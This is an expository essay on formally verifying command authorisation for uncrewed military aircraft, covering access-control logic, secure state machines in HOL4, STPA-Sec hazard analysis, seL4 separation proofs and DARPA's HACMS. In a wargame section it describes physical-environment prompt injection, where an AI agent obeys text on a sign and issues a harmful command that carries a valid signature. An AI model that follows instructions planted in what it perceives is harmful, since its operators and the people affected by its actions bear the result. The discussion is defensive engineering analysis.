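Orders often pass through several hands, and this is where writing down the premises pays off most. Chin, Muccio, Older and Vestal published an example in *Policy-Based Design and Verification for Mission Assurance* (2010). A ground controller asks for an air strike, an airborne controller relays the request to the theatre commander, the commander approves it, and the order reaches the pilot. In a simplified form the messages are:

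1. Ground says request.
2. Airborne | Ground says request.
3. Theatre says strike.
4. Airborne | Theatre says strike.

The theatre commander never hears from the ground controller directly, so the commander needs the premises "Airborne reps Ground on request" and "Ground controls request" to treat message 2 as a real request. Similarly, the pilot needs "Airborne reps Theatre on strike" and "Theatre controls strike" to derive strike from message 4.

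The pilot's proof uses message 4 and two premises, but not messages 1 to 3. The proof is therefore the same even if the airborne controller invents the approval or an enemy takes over the controller's radio. On an organisation chart the airborne controller only passes messages along, but "Airborne reps Theatre on strike" lets whoever holds that post start a strike by quoting the commander.

The obvious repair is to have the theatre commander sign the approval and the airborne controller forward it unopened. The pilot then reasons from the commander's key, as in the release example, and can drop the premise about the airborne controller. The controller can still lose or withhold the message, or forward last week's approval, which the core logic cannot recognise as old.

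### Adding integrity levels

Some rules depend on how trustworthy a component is and do not name it. The usual model for this is Kenneth Biba's from the 1970s, in which a component may write to data only if the component's integrity level is at least as high as the data's. The manual by Chin includes an example of this kind. The logic needs only one addition to the Kripke structure, a function L that gives each principal a level, and the ordering Oi that compares levels. Then

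E(level(P) ≤ level(Q)) = W if L(P) is at or below L(Q) in the ordering, and ∅ otherwise.

Suppose the route and the planner have medium integrity, the payload settings high and the camera driver low. A single rule covers all the software that might change the route:

(level(Route) ≤ level(P)) ⊃ (P controls change-route).

The planner satisfies the condition and gets the authority, but the camera driver does not. Under a matching rule for the payload settings, neither does. The ordering may be partial, so two contractors' software can have levels that are not comparable, and then neither may write to the other's data. Secrecy levels work the same way through Os. The labels are premises like any others, so if somebody marks the camera driver "high" to get it through a test, the logic will give it control of the payload settings.

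### Stolen keys

If a thief signs a release command with the commander's key, "K says release" is true because a correctly signed message arrived. The theorem is still valid, but its premise "K speaks for Commander" is false. Chin writes that the HOL implementation reduces human error to erroneous inputs, "which are easily detected". That seems right for a misspelt command but much too optimistic for a stolen key, which rechecking the proof would not reveal.

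The policy can at least limit the damage from a stolen key. With "(Alice & Carol) controls release", a thief needs two keys. If an operator's key represents the operator only on camera commands, a thief can't use it for anything else. Both measures have drawbacks in a crisis, when, for example, Carol may be out of reach.

### Contradictory policies

A contradictory policy is worse than an incomplete one, because every action follows from it. Suppose an aircraft's policy contains two lines that each look sensible, "Commander controls release" and "linkLost ⊃ ¬release". If the commander orders a release and the radio link fails before the aircraft has dealt with the order, release follows from the commander's authority and ¬release follows from the lost link. One can then derive any other action from the contradiction, such as a landing or a dive. HOL4 will correctly accept the resulting theorem,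 because it covers only Kripke structures that satisfy all the premises, and no structure does.

Finding one structure that satisfies all the premises together is enough to rule this out. For the release order above, the structure needs only a single world, where release is true and every principal's relation leads from that world to itself. The check has to include messages and facts as well as policy. The two lines about the lost link become inconsistent only when the order and the failure coincide, so an engineer who tested the policy alone would find nothing wrong.

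A policy can pass this test and still fail in a less obvious way. Suppose the engineer repairs the policy by limiting the commander's authority, "¬linkLost ⊃ (Commander controls release)", but keeps the line "linkLost ⊃ ¬release". The premises are now consistent even when the order and the failure coincide. But HOL4 requires a premise to be true at every world, so when the link is lost, release is false at every world. A commander who says release must therefore reach no worlds, and a principal who reaches no worlds says everything, including "land". If the policy also has "Commander controls land", the aircraft can prove that it should land, although nobody gave that order. The same problem arises when a commander orders both "release" and "not release".

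The better repair is to delete the prohibition and keep only the limit on authority. Then, when the link is lost, no premise gives the commander control of release, so the order has no effect. The engineer can confirm this with a structure of two worlds, where release is true in only one, landing is false in both, and the commander's relation leads from each world only to the one where release is true. The premises hold in this structure, but neither release nor landing is true in both worlds. More generally, for each action that nobody has ordered, there should be a structure that satisfies the premises and makes the action false in at least one world.

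Garg and Pfenning's logic BL, presented in *Stateful Authorization Logic*, pushes policy writers in this direction from the start. BL is intuitionistic, meaning it has no proof by contradiction, so an author has to state the conditions that allow access rather than list those that forbid it. Brucker, Bruegger and Wolff (2026) avoid the problem differently, in the prover Isabelle/HOL. Their Unified Policy Framework models a policy as a function from requests to decisions. A function cannot return both "grant" and "deny" for one request, so the author has to resolve any conflict when writing the policy. This may well be the more robust choice for a small onboard monitor, though a bare decision does not record the chain of trust that made the air-strike example informative.

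### Old orders and dismissed commanders

The statement "K says release" does not include when K gave the order. Abadi and colleagues left timestamps and lifetimes out of their 1993 calculus and did not try to explain how a principal knows that a message is recent. An attacker who records a valid order can replay it a day later, and the logic will justify a second release. The software that receives messages has to reject the copy before it is used as a premise.

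BL formulas can include time intervals. "s @ [u1, u2]" means that s holds from time u1 to time u2 and does not imply anything about other times, so a commander could approve a release only between 14:00 and 14:30. BL also has predicates that an outside procedure checks against the current state of the system. Garg and Pfenning used both features for rules about American intelligence files. A working paper, for instance, is open to readers its owner approves, for at most 90 days after it enters that stage. They argue against treating time as part of the current state, because a policy could then never refer to two different moments.

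Combining time with state creates a problem that matters for aircraft. "The link is up @ [14:00, 15:00]" naturally means that the link stays up for the whole hour, but a component that has to decide at 14:10 cannot know whether it will. Garg and Pfenning deliberately chose a different reading to rule out such policies, because no mechanism could enforce them.

Dismissing a commander is harder to express than an expiry date because in Chin's logic, as in most, a new premise never cancels an old conclusion. Suppose the authority S has certified key K2 for Bob, and an engineer tries to revoke the certificate by adding "¬(K2 speaks for Bob)". If S controls the statement that K2 speaks for Bob, the premises now contradict each other. If the engineer has removed that control but left the certificate in place, S now says every statement, true or false. S says whatever is true at all the worlds it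 reaches, and "speaks for" is true at every world or at none, so an authority that falsely vouches for a key must reach no worlds. S therefore also says that a stranger's key speaks for the commander, and if the policy gives S control over that statement, the aircraft will accept it. Abadi and colleagues gave a formula with this meaning as an example of one that is true in their semantics but can't be proved from their axioms. HOL4 users can prove it because they can reason directly from the semantics.

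So revocation means removing the premise. Capozucca, Cristiá and colleagues (2024) give an example of a formal treatment for the Brewer–Nash model, which keeps a consultant who has seen one client's secrets from passing them to a competitor. In that model a person can lose write access. They describe the changes as explicit steps and provide machine-checked proofs of all their theorems.

Some newer work on policy verification still assumes that rules are only added. Gheorghiu (2026), in *Verification of Robust Properties for Access Control Policies*, gives a method for proving properties that hold under every later extension of a policy. The method could check a restriction on the commander while the choice between Alice and Carol is still open, whereas tools such as Amazon's Zelkova can do so only by examining each completed policy. The guarantee no longer applies once a rule is retracted,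 which a military policy has to allow because commanders are relieved, keys expire and aircraft change hands in mid-flight. In Chin's designs, the current list of premises is part of a state machine's configuration, so a change of command changes the configuration.

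## State machines that act only on authorised commands

A list of premises affects an aircraft only if some mechanism checks it before each action. Certified Security by Design is Chin's method for designing that mechanism and proving that it works. Chin explains in Syracuse University's *Certified Security by Design* that "certified" means "prove it", so that people other than the designers can verify the result.

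A state machine is a set of states plus rules for moving between them when an input arrives. Chin points out that most descriptions of state machines leave out security policy. A typical one would move a payload controller from "armed" to "released" on the input "release", whoever sent it. In a secure state machine, every transition depends on an authentication check and an authorisation proof. *Security Property Verification by Transition Model* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, gives another reason to describe policies through transitions: the meaning of an access policy is often hidden in how its rules interact, especially when an organisation combines several policies.

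Chin took his inspiration from chip design. Lynn Conway and Carver Mead devised a small set of simplified rules and idealised components that made it feasible for one person, even a student, to design a chip from its architecture to the layout of its transistors. Few engineers in the 1970s believed this was possible. Chin wants to do the same for security, with idealised cryptography in place of idealised transistors.

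### What the machine keeps track of

A configuration is a snapshot of everything that determines the machine's next step. In Chin's HOL4 definition, it has five parts:

- an authentication function, which identifies the source of a message, for example by checking its signature;
- a security context, which is a list of certificates, policy statements and trust assumptions in the access-control logic;
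- an input stream of waiting messages;
- the current state;
- an output stream of results so far.

Suppose that Alice approved the mission before take-off and that technicians loaded her signed approval onto the aircraft. K_A, K_B and K_P are the public keys of Alice, Bob and the planner. To keep the example short, Alice's and Bob's keys speak directly for their roles. The security context is

1. K_A speaks for Commander
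2. Commander controls go
3. K_A says go
4. K_B speaks for Operator
5. go ⊃ (Operator controls release)
6. K_P speaks for Planner
7. (Planner says release) ⊃ trap

The proposition "trap" means that the machine should block the command and report it.

Messages arrive as bits, which the aircraft has to turn into formulas. In Chin's example format, a message names its sender and recipient and carries an encrypted order, the encrypted key to that order and a signature. The receiver recovers the key, decrypts the order and checks the signature. Chin's HOL4 theorem then links a message that passes these checks to a formula such as "Alice | Commander says go", in both directions. This link matters because the same bits can have different meanings. For example, 111 stands for seven in ordinary binary and for minus one in the usual notation for signed numbers. If the radio software and the policy author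 interpreted a field differently, a correct proof could justify the wrong action.

### One order, three outcomes

Suppose the next message contains the order "release". What happens depends on who sent it.

If Bob sent the message, the signature passes and the machine can use the premise "K_B says release". Line 4 turns this into "Operator says release". Lines 1 to 3 derive "go" from Alice's approval, and line 5 then gives the operator authority over the release. The machine can therefore derive "release", and it executes the order. It changes its state from "armed" to "released", removes the message from the input stream and adds a report to the output stream.

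If the planner sent the command, the signature check also passes, because the planner is a legitimate component with its own key. But in this case trap follows from lines 6 and 7, and release does not. (The two-world structure from the release-order example can be extended to show this, with "go" and "trap" true at both worlds.) The machine stays in "armed" and reports the refusal. Chin borrowed trapping from Popek and Goldberg's 1974 account of virtual machines, in which a monitor takes over whenever an ordinary program attempts an instruction reserved for the supervisor.

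If an intruder without a valid key sends a message, the signature check fails, and the machine discards the message without gaining a new premise from it. Trapping and discarding both leave the payload where it is, but they are worth recording separately. A trap means that a component with a valid key requested something beyond its authority, which suggests a fault or a compromise. A discarded message may be only radio noise.

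### The transition theorem

Let x be the next message, rest the messages behind it, s the state and outs the outputs so far. Two functions, next and out, compute the new state and the new output. Then define

C = ⟨auth, ctx, x :: rest, s, outs⟩

C′ = ⟨auth, ctx, rest, next(s, exec release), out(s, exec release) :: outs⟩

The theorem for executing a release is

(C moves to C′ by exec release, under M) ⟺ auth(x) ∧ Interp(M, C) ∧ M sat release.

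M is short for a Kripke structure with its two orderings. Interp(M, C), which Chin's HOL4 files call CFGInterpret, means that M satisfies every formula in the context and the formula that x stands for. In words, the machine executes the release if and only if the message passes the authentication check, the premises hold, and release holds. The theorem for trapping, which Chin describes in detail, has the same form with "trap" in place of "release".

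The left-to-right direction of the execution theorem rules out unauthorised releases, since any release must have met the conditions. The right-to-left direction rules out a machine that refuses Bob's valid order. In the trapping theorem, the right-to-left direction stops the planner, and the left-to-right direction prevents the machine from blocking Bob without a reason.

Hoare logic, the standard method of program verification, shows that a condition holding before a program runs is enough to ensure a result afterwards. Access security also needs the condition to be necessary, so that if the payload was released, the order must have been valid. In *Access Hoare Logic*, Beckmann and Setzer (2025) argue that access security needs a fundamentally different approach from correctness. They define a separate logic for it and prove that logic sound and complete.

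The last condition in the transition theorem, "M sat release", is easy to misread. It concerns a single structure, and in some structures release is true at every world by coincidence. That can be so even when the message came from the planner. All three conditions then hold although nobody with authority ordered anything. To exclude this, the engineer has to prove a further theorem about the particular context and message:

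for every M, Interp(M, C) ⟹ M sat release.

The derivation from lines 1 to 5 proves this for Bob's order, and HOL4 will accept it, but the claim is false for the planner's order. Chin proves a theorem of this kind for trapping, and an auditor should look for one for every action, because only this part of the proof depends on authority.

The transition theorem also does not ensure that each message has exactly one outcome. If Bob's ground station and the planner share a key, a release order signed with that key implies both "release" and "trap", so the machine may do either. Now suppose the authentication function accepts the camera driver's key, but no line of the context mentions the driver. If the driver sends "release", neither "release" nor "trap" follows, so no transition applies and the message stays at the front of the queue, blocking Bob's orders.

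An engineer cannot repair the second fault by adding "trap whatever isn't authorised" to the policy, because the access-control logic has no formula for "this does not follow from the premises". Instead, the engineer has to either write a trap line for every principal or put the default into the definition of the machine, and then prove that every possible message leads to exactly one of the three outcomes.

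### One proof for machines of any size

HOL4's logic is higher-order, so a theorem can begin "for every function next". In first-order logic, variables can stand for objects such as messages and states, but not for functions on them. Chin's transition theorems hold for any authentication function, context, next-state function and output function, whatever the types of the states and commands. The proof uses the definition of a transition without listing the states, so its length doesn't depend on how many states the machine has, even if there are infinitely many.

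To get a theorem about a particular controller, the engineer substitutes that controller's functions for the variables. If a new commander takes over or the aircraft switches to a different signature scheme, the engineer changes a parameter and proves again that release follows from the new context. The general theorem needs no new proof.

The generality has a cost, which is that a theorem about every next-state function covers the silly ones as well. Suppose a programmer writes next so that "trap release" moves the state to "released". The machine then traps the planner's order exactly when it should, and the payload falls off. The transition theorem is still true. So the project also needs proofs about its own functions, for example that for all states s and commands c,

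s ≠ released ⟹ next(s, trap c) ≠ released and next(s, discard) ≠ released.

It needs a similar statement for execution, that no command except "release" leads to "released". These proofs are usually short, but someone has to think to write them.

The security context needs as much protection as the payload, because an attacker who can insert "K_X speaks for Operator" into it can send release orders that pass every check. Any command that adds or removes a premise in flight should therefore go through the same authentication and authorisation as "release".

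### Authorised but unwise

A secure state machine checks who ordered an action, but not whether the order was good. If a planner with authority over the route chooses one through a thunderstorm, the order passes every check and the machine executes it.

Test pilots have already had to deal with bad decisions that software was authorised to make. *A Rulebook for Surprises* (Search, 2026) describes testing collaborative combat aircraft, which are uncrewed aircraft meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. A single keystroke changed the job from pilot to "something like a dog handler". On its first live flight, the autonomy software had to keep to a set altitude, airspeed and area. According to Avi-Go's *US Air Force Urged to Develop Agent-Specific Manuals*, the aircraft made an inappropriate turn, and Search put it on a pre-planned heading to avert a possible mid-air collision. The software presumably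 had the authority to turn, in which case an access-control proof would not have helped. Preventing the turn would require a monitor that checks the command itself, for example against the distance to other aircraft.

Narrowing the planner's authority until it can do nothing surprising could also prevent useful actions. Search notes that unexpected behaviour from such a system can be good, and existing manuals do not teach operators to tell a clever adaptation from a malfunction. A policy author has to make the same distinction before the flight.

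The model also has no clock, because its input stream is a list that orders messages without attaching times to them. The theorem guarantees that when Bob's order reaches the front of the list, the release is available as the machine's next step. It does not guarantee that the order ever reaches the front or that the machine ever takes the step. "Every valid order eventually takes effect" is a liveness property, meaning that something good must eventually happen, and it needs a separate proof with assumptions about the radio and processor scheduling. Proving that an order takes effect within a deadline, such as 200 milliseconds, requires a model that includes time.

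A replayed order also passes a signature check, because the signature on the copy is genuine. The usual remedy is to number the orders, store the last accepted number, and reject any message whose number is not higher. The check then depends on what the machine has stored as well as on the message, so the designer also has to prove that each accepted order updates the stored number.

"Released" is just a value in the model. Whether a latch opens and the payload separates cleanly depends on wiring, motors and airflow, which need separate models and tests.

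### Hashes that never collide

To sign an order, Bob's ground station computes a hash of it and encrypts the hash with Bob's private key. The aircraft decrypts the signature with Bob's public key and compares the result with its own hash of the order it received. Chin proves in HOL4 that this check succeeds if and only if the sent and received messages are identical and come from the same principal. The proof relies on the idealised property

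hash(m₁) = hash(m₂) ⟺ m₁ = m₂.

Real hash functions fall far short of this. A common hash size is 256 bits, which gives 2²⁵⁶ possible values. There are 2²⁵⁷ messages of 257 bits, twice as many, so at least two of them must share a hash. Among 1,000-byte messages, an average of 2⁷⁷⁴⁴ share each value.

Adding the idealised property to HOL4 as an axiom about a function from 257-bit strings to 256-bit strings would, by the counting argument, create a contradiction, and every statement would then be provable. Chin avoids this by defining a new datatype of digests, with "hash" as its constructor. This type has a separate digest for every message, however long, so a digest in effect contains the whole message. The definition is consistent, but the theorem applies only to these digests and not to any hash function that an aircraft could run.

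An attacker who can construct a collision, which is a pair of messages with the same hash, might get Bob to sign a harmless camera test whose hash matches that of a release order, and then attach his signature to the release order. The aircraft's check would pass, although the model's check would fail. In a real attack of this sort, the Flame spyware, discovered in 2012, used a collision in MD5, an old hash function, to pass as Microsoft software.

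The usual reply is that nobody can find a collision in a good hash function. The best general method is to hash different messages until two results match, which takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts for a 256-bit hash. At a billion billion attempts per second, that would take roughly ten trillion years.

Digital signatures are a reasonable defence as long as no one finds a shortcut to forging them, but they rest on a conjecture about what attackers can compute. In 2026, AI systems found new weaknesses in cryptography that was already in use. Because the authentication function is a parameter in Chin's theorem, engineers can replace a broken signature scheme without redoing the general proof. For the same reason, they cannot tell from the proof whether a scheme has been broken.

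Specialised tools can replace part of the idealisation with something more exact. CyBOK's reference guide *Formal Methods for Security* includes four: Tamarin, ProVerif, CryptoVerif and EasyCrypt. Tamarin and ProVerif normally idealise cryptography much as Chin does, but they also model an attacker who intercepts and recombines messages. CryptoVerif and EasyCrypt can work with probabilities. If one of them showed, under a standard hardness assumption, that an attacker has a chance of at most ε of forging any order during the mission, then the chance of the aircraft acting on a forged order would also be at most ε, provided that the HOL4 theorem's other assumptions hold. For now, combining the two results would probably require an argument on paper.

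### From a mission to a policy

The running example began with a given security context. Chin, Brooks and colleagues (2018) presented a method that starts earlier, with a statement of the mission. The method, System-Theoretic and Technical Operational Risk Management (STORM), combines Certified Security by Design with STPA-Sec, a form of hazard analysis developed by William Young, who also co-authored STORM, and Nancy Leveson of MIT.

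STPA-Sec begins with the losses that the organisation can't accept, and not with a list of likely attackers or a checklist of security measures. The list of losses is usually short, and nobody has to guess an enemy's plans to write it. For the aircraft, one loss is the death of friendly troops. The analysts next look for hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to a loss, such as a payload released outside the target area. They draw a diagram of who controls what, from the commander down to the payload, and go through each control action on it. There are four general ways for a control action to be unsafe, and they place quite different demands on a proof:

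| How "release" can be unsafe | Example | What a proof would need |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gives it when it is dangerous | The planner releases the payload with no human decision | A policy on who may order a release |
| It is missing when the mission needs it | The aircraft ignores Bob's valid order | The two-way theorem and a liveness property |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | Bob orders the release before Alice has approved | A policy that depends on earlier events, and a clock for lateness |
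| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The bay doors stay open after the release | A model of the payload's behaviour |

The analysts then ask how each case could happen. STPA-Sec considers deliberate causes, such as a stolen key, as well as the accidental ones that a safety analysis would cover. This produces a set of constraints, one of which might be "only an operator may release the payload, and only after the commander has approved the mission". That constraint becomes line 5 of the context, "go ⊃ (Operator controls release)".

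The next step is Certified Security by Design. The engineers write the constraints as formulas, build a secure state machine, and prove in HOL4 that it executes actions if and only if they are authenticated and authorised. Chin and colleagues demonstrate the whole sequence on a payload controller for an uncrewed aircraft. The aircraft's mission is air interdiction, which means attacking enemy forces and supplies before they reach the battle. They also applied STORM to a secure memory loader for the F-16 fighter and to a networked thermostat, so the method is not limited to one kind of machine. The proof does not establish whether the resulting controllers would survive a determined attack. The best evidence for that would be a test like the one DARPA commissioned for the Little Bird.

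### STORM-AI and the FQ-X

STORM-AI, the 2026 version by Chin and colleagues, divides the work into four models:

1. The mission model describes the mission.
2. The protection model deals with the control of losses.
3. The security model is a secure state machine.
4. The behaviour model is a high-level state machine that specifies what the hardware should do.

Each pair of models comes with a "trustworthiness context", evidence that helps the people responsible decide whether they can accept the remaining risk. The worked example places the FQ-X, a collaborative combat aircraft, in a Taiwan Strait scenario that draws on a concept from the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. HOL4 verifies all the security properties, and the appendices contain the complete FQ-X theories, which should let outsiders check the proofs.

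For AI agents, STORM-AI uses the PAGE framework (percepts, actions, goals and environment), whose four headings also appear in the 1995 edition of Russell and Norvig's AI textbook. For the route planner, the percepts might be position, fuel and radar warnings. Its actions are proposed changes of route, its goal is to reach the target area with little exposure to enemy fire, and its environment is contested airspace with unreliable satellite navigation. The actions translate directly into access-control policy because each one is a request that can be authorised or refused. The other headings matter just as much for safety but fit the logic less well. If an enemy feeds the planner a false position, or if a route with little exposure to fire crosses a city, the planner can do harm without exceeding its authority.

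HOL4 can check that a release follows from the context and that the state machine's transitions obey the policy. It could also check that one formal model implements another. It cannot check that the analysts thought of every loss, that their diagram matches the real chain of command, or that "go" in line 5 means what Alice's superiors mean by approval. Chin and colleagues describe STORM-AI as "faithfully preserving commander's intent" from the mission down to the hardware specification. HOL4 can support that claim once the intent is written as formulas, but writing those formulas takes human judgement, and the evidence in the trustworthiness contexts is most valuable for that step.

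In the US Air Force patent *Method for executing single-use systems*, Jabbour, Devendorf and Zeliff (2022) similarly go from an analysis based on STPA-Sec to a mission state machine with machine-checked proofs. (Devendorf also co-wrote STORM.) They would then turn the state machine into hardware with a randomised design, use it for a single mission of about twelve hours, and wipe or destroy it, so that an enemy has little time to find a weakness. They describe translating the mission into a state machine as "highly manual" and expect that engineers could largely automate the rest after more research. To save labour, they suggest reusing the state machine for recurring missions, but warn that each reuse needs careful justification.

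The patent describes the proofs less carefully, stating that if they are valid, one can be confident that they satisfy "the mission requirements, and only the mission requirements". This would be right if the formulas captured the mission perfectly, but they come from the manual phase.

### Hazards that the analysts missed

A wargame at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute gives some idea of how well people do the manual part. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes a swarm of drones that guards a base's perimeter. An AI agent directs the drones, a computer-vision model looks for intruders, and one person supervises. The defending team used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks and choose countermeasures. The attacking team used a modified version of the same method, without knowing how the system worked inside.

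The two teams identified the same four losses, though they ranked their importance differently, and most of the same hazards. The defenders missed the hazard that a drone might become uncontrollable, which seems a serious omission. The attackers came up with 21 attacks, of which 20 were relevant to the actual system. The defenders had not anticipated 11 of the 21, and 10 were at least partly successful.

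The attackers' obvious trick, disguising their troops as friendly forces, failed because the defenders had planned for friendly troops to carry machine-readable tags. The defenders had no answer to a subtler trick. The drones automatically leave their route to investigate anything ambiguous, so the attackers created ambiguous signals in one place and approached from another. The attackers also proposed patterned patches to hide a person from the vision model, but whether these would work depended on practical tests.

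This was a single exercise with few attacks, so the percentages should not be taken as a general measure of STPA-Sec. Walsh and colleagues conclude that the method helps defenders anticipate attacks. Still, a team that used the recommended analysis missed about half of the attacks that a competent opponent thought of, and HOL4 proofs do not cover constraints that nobody has identified.

Access control would also have done little against most of these attacks. Walsh and colleagues list twenty, including jamming a drone's radio, draining its battery, stringing fine wires across its flight path and using mirrors to confuse its laser sensors. None depends on a forged command. The closest is prompt injection through the physical environment, where, for example, an AI agent treats the text on a sign in view of a camera as an instruction. The agent would then issue the harmful command itself, with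 a valid signature. A secure state machine can trap that command only if the agent has no authority over the action, which is a good reason to give such an agent as little authority as the mission allows.

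## Separation kernels on uncrewed aircraft

A secure state machine protects an aircraft only if other software cannot alter or bypass it. The state machine shares a processor and memory with other programs, such as the camera driver. If the driver can write to the memory that holds the security context, an attacker who controls the driver can add a premise or swap a key. If the driver can send messages directly to the flight computer, the attacker can bypass the state machine. The transition theorem remains true in both cases, because it describes a machine whose configuration changes only through its own transitions.

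Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017) describes an attack of the first kind, which the project staged in April 2017 on a quadcopter with deliberately insecure software. Mock attackers got in over Wi-Fi through camera software running in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. A flaw let them reach memory outside the virtual machine, where they found the keys for the ground-station link and overwrote them with their own. The ground station lost contact, and the quadcopter landed in "hostile territory" on the attackers' command.

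An operating-system kernel controls the hardware and keeps programs out of each other's memory. A separation kernel is a small kernel that keeps programs apart except where the designers grant access. seL4 is a general-purpose kernel that engineers can configure as a separation kernel. It has about 10,000 lines of C, compared with millions in Linux, because it leaves drivers and file systems to ordinary programs.

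### Capabilities

A program on seL4 can affect something outside itself only through a capability, which is a reference to an object with a set of rights over it. The objects include regions of memory, threads (running programs or parts of them) and endpoints, through which threads exchange messages. seL4 stores the capabilities in its own memory and programs refer to them by position, so a program that makes up a position still cannot forge a capability.

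Suppose the aircraft's mission computer runs a radio driver, a checker (the secure state machine), camera software and a bus driver that passes commands to the flight computer. The radio driver and the camera software each have a capability to send messages to the checker. Only the checker has a capability to send messages to the bus driver, so every command has to pass through the checker. The quadcopter in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* had much the same layout, with a cryptography component in the checker's place.

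When the checker sends a command, seL4 checks only that it holds the right capability, not whether it should have it. Engineers decide which capabilities each component gets when they set up the system, and the policy proofs in the previous sections can guide them. But a system of this size contains tens of thousands of objects and capabilities, and one mistake could let a command bypass the checker. The seL4 developers therefore wrote CAmkES, a tool that generates the capabilities from a diagram of components and connections, along with a proof that the capabilities match the diagram. Another program installs the capabilities at start-up. By 2018 the developers had proved a detailed model of that program correct, but not its code.

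### Integrity and authority confinement

The main access-control theorems use a much simpler description than the full list of capabilities. *seL4 Enforces Integrity* (Sewell, Winwood and colleagues) describes a policy as a graph. Each node is a label, such as "camera" or "checker", that covers all the objects of one component. Each arrow is a kind of authority that one label has over another, such as Read, Write, Send or Grant (the right to pass on capabilities along with messages). A state fits a policy if the policy includes every authority that exists in the state.

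Suppose that component c makes a call to seL4, and that the call changes the state from s to s′. The two theorems are then

Integrity: if s fits p, then p allows c to make every change between s and s′.

Authority confinement: if s fits p, then s′ fits p.

The integrity theorem covers a single call. The confinement theorem shows that the policy still fits the system's state afterwards, so integrity applies to the next call as well. Because a sequence of permitted changes is itself a permitted change, the two theorems together cover runs of any length. If the camera software may only send messages to the checker, it can alter at most two things outside itself: the state of their shared endpoint and the place where the checker receives messages. It can't overwrite a key, whatever code an attacker runs in it. This holds without anyone inspecting the camera software, which matters a great deal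 when that software includes all of Linux.

Sewell and colleagues proved both theorems in Isabelle/HOL for policies that meet four conditions:

- The running component has full authority over itself.
- It does not have full control over any other component.
- If one component can grant capabilities to another, each has full control over the other. Given the second condition, the running component can exchange capabilities only with software that shares its label.
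- It has the authority to deliver the message that announces an interrupt (a signal from a device), since a device may interrupt whichever component is running.

Under the third condition, the policy has to rule out grants between components that distrust each other, so authority cannot spread between them. Some components need to redistribute authority, however, such as one that transfers control of the camera from one ground station to another. The theorems do not apply while such a component runs, so engineers have to verify its code.

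The guarantee also applies only between components with different labels. If an engineer gives the checker and the camera software the same label, both theorems still hold, but neither protects the checker from the camera software.

### Why the second proof was cheap

The seL4 team had already proved functional correctness, meaning that the C code does only what an abstract specification of the kernel allows. This took about 25 person-years. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) divides the work differently, giving 11 person-years for the proof and 9 for research on the tools. Proving integrity and authority confinement took about 10 person-months.

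The second proof took much less effort mainly because it was about the specification, and the functional correctness proof then carried the results over to the C code. Sewell and colleagues give an example of the work this avoided. seL4 records which capabilities derive from which others, and the C code stores this record as a linked list. When a component deletes one of its own capabilities, seL4 has to adjust pointers in neighbouring entries. Those entries may belong to other components, so in C the change looks like a breach of integrity. The specification stores the record as a simple map from each capability to its parent, so the deletion affects only the component that deletes the capability.

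The coarse policy also helped because it lets a component change anything under its own label, so many steps of the proof only had to show that a function changed nothing else. The team had twice tried to prove that seL4 follows a textbook model of how capabilities spread, but got stuck because a single seL4 call performs several of the model's steps at once. They estimated that proving integrity directly for the C code would have taken about as long as proving functional correctness had.

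### What a component can learn

Integrity limits what a component can change, but an attacker can steal a key just by reading it. In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved a theorem about what information components can obtain. They divide the system into partitions, each with its own programs and memory, and use the access-control policy to derive which partitions may send information to which others.

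The theorem compares two possible runs of the system. Take a partition q and a number of steps n. Let Sources be the set of partitions, including q itself, whose information the policy allows to reach q within those n steps. If the runs start from states s and t and end in s′ and t′, then

s and t agree on the scheduler and on all of Sources ⟹ s′ and t′ agree on q.

Suppose two runs start in states that differ only in the checker's secret key. If the policy allows no information to flow from the checker to the camera, the camera's partition ends up the same in both runs, so nothing in it can depend on the key. If the checker replies to the camera's messages, the policy does allow a flow, and whether the key stays secret depends on the checker's code. Even without a reply, seL4's standard messages create a small flow of information back to the sender, because the sender waits until the receiver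 is ready.

This theorem needs a much more restrictive configuration than integrity does:

- Only the timer may interrupt the processor. Drivers have to keep checking their devices for new data.
- No device may write directly to memory without going through the processor. Fast network cards normally do this, so the condition is awkward for an aircraft that streams video.
- Channels between partitions must be permanent. seL4 destroys an object when its last capability disappears, so a component that deletes a capability could otherwise find out whether another component still holds one.
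- Partitions take turns on a single processor according to a fixed schedule.

The theorem does not cover timing. For example, a partition can overrun its turn by calling seL4 just before the turn ends, and the next partition may detect the delay. All the theorems in this section also assume that the hardware and start-up code work correctly. At first they assumed the same of the compiler, but a later proof extended them to the machine code for one type of ARM processor.

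The proof took about 51 person-months. Murray and colleagues spent 23 of them making the specification more deterministic. Where a specification leaves a choice open, the C code might base that choice on a secret, so the team had to remove every open choice that a program could observe. They also found several channels that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years.

### HACMS: what flew

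DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) tried these ideas on real vehicles between 2012 and 2017. Rockwell Collins led the team for aircraft. It developed its methods on the quadcopter, called the SMACCMcopter after the project's initials, and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the Unmanned Little Bird. Both had a mission computer for communications and the camera, and a separate flight computer. By the end, their software was a mixture:

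| Part | Quadcopter | Little Bird |
|---|---|---|
| Mission computer's kernel | seL4 | seL4 |
| Flight computer's operating system | eChronos, verified | VxWorks, a commercial product without a proof |
| Flight control | Rewritten in Ivory | Partly Ivory; the innermost control loop stayed in the old C |
| Ground-station commands | Ivory | Ivory |
| Camera software | Isolated in a Linux virtual machine | Isolated in a Linux virtual machine |
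| Data recorder | None | Isolated in a Linux virtual machine |

Ivory, a programming language designed for the project, rules out common memory errors, though its developers had not finished proving that its compiler preserves this guarantee. Ivory does not ensure that a program behaves as intended.

Fisher and colleagues report proving three properties of the whole system for the first version of the quadcopter: it was free of memory errors, it discarded any malformed or unauthenticated message, and any valid message that reached it would eventually affect the motors. The last is a liveness property, the kind that requires a separate proof when using Chin's state machines.

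The seL4 proofs did not fully cover the kernel on either aircraft. In 2018 the full set of proofs covered one version of the kernel for ARM processors. For the ARM version that supports virtual machines, which the quadcopter presumably used, only the functional correctness proof was complete. The Little Bird's mission computer had an Intel Core i7, and the functional correctness proof for that type of processor still had gaps when the project ended. The proofs for both versions also left out the hardware that stops devices from writing to the wrong memory. The theorems about integrity and information flow therefore applied to kernels closely related to the ones that flew, which is good evidence about the two aircraft but not proof.

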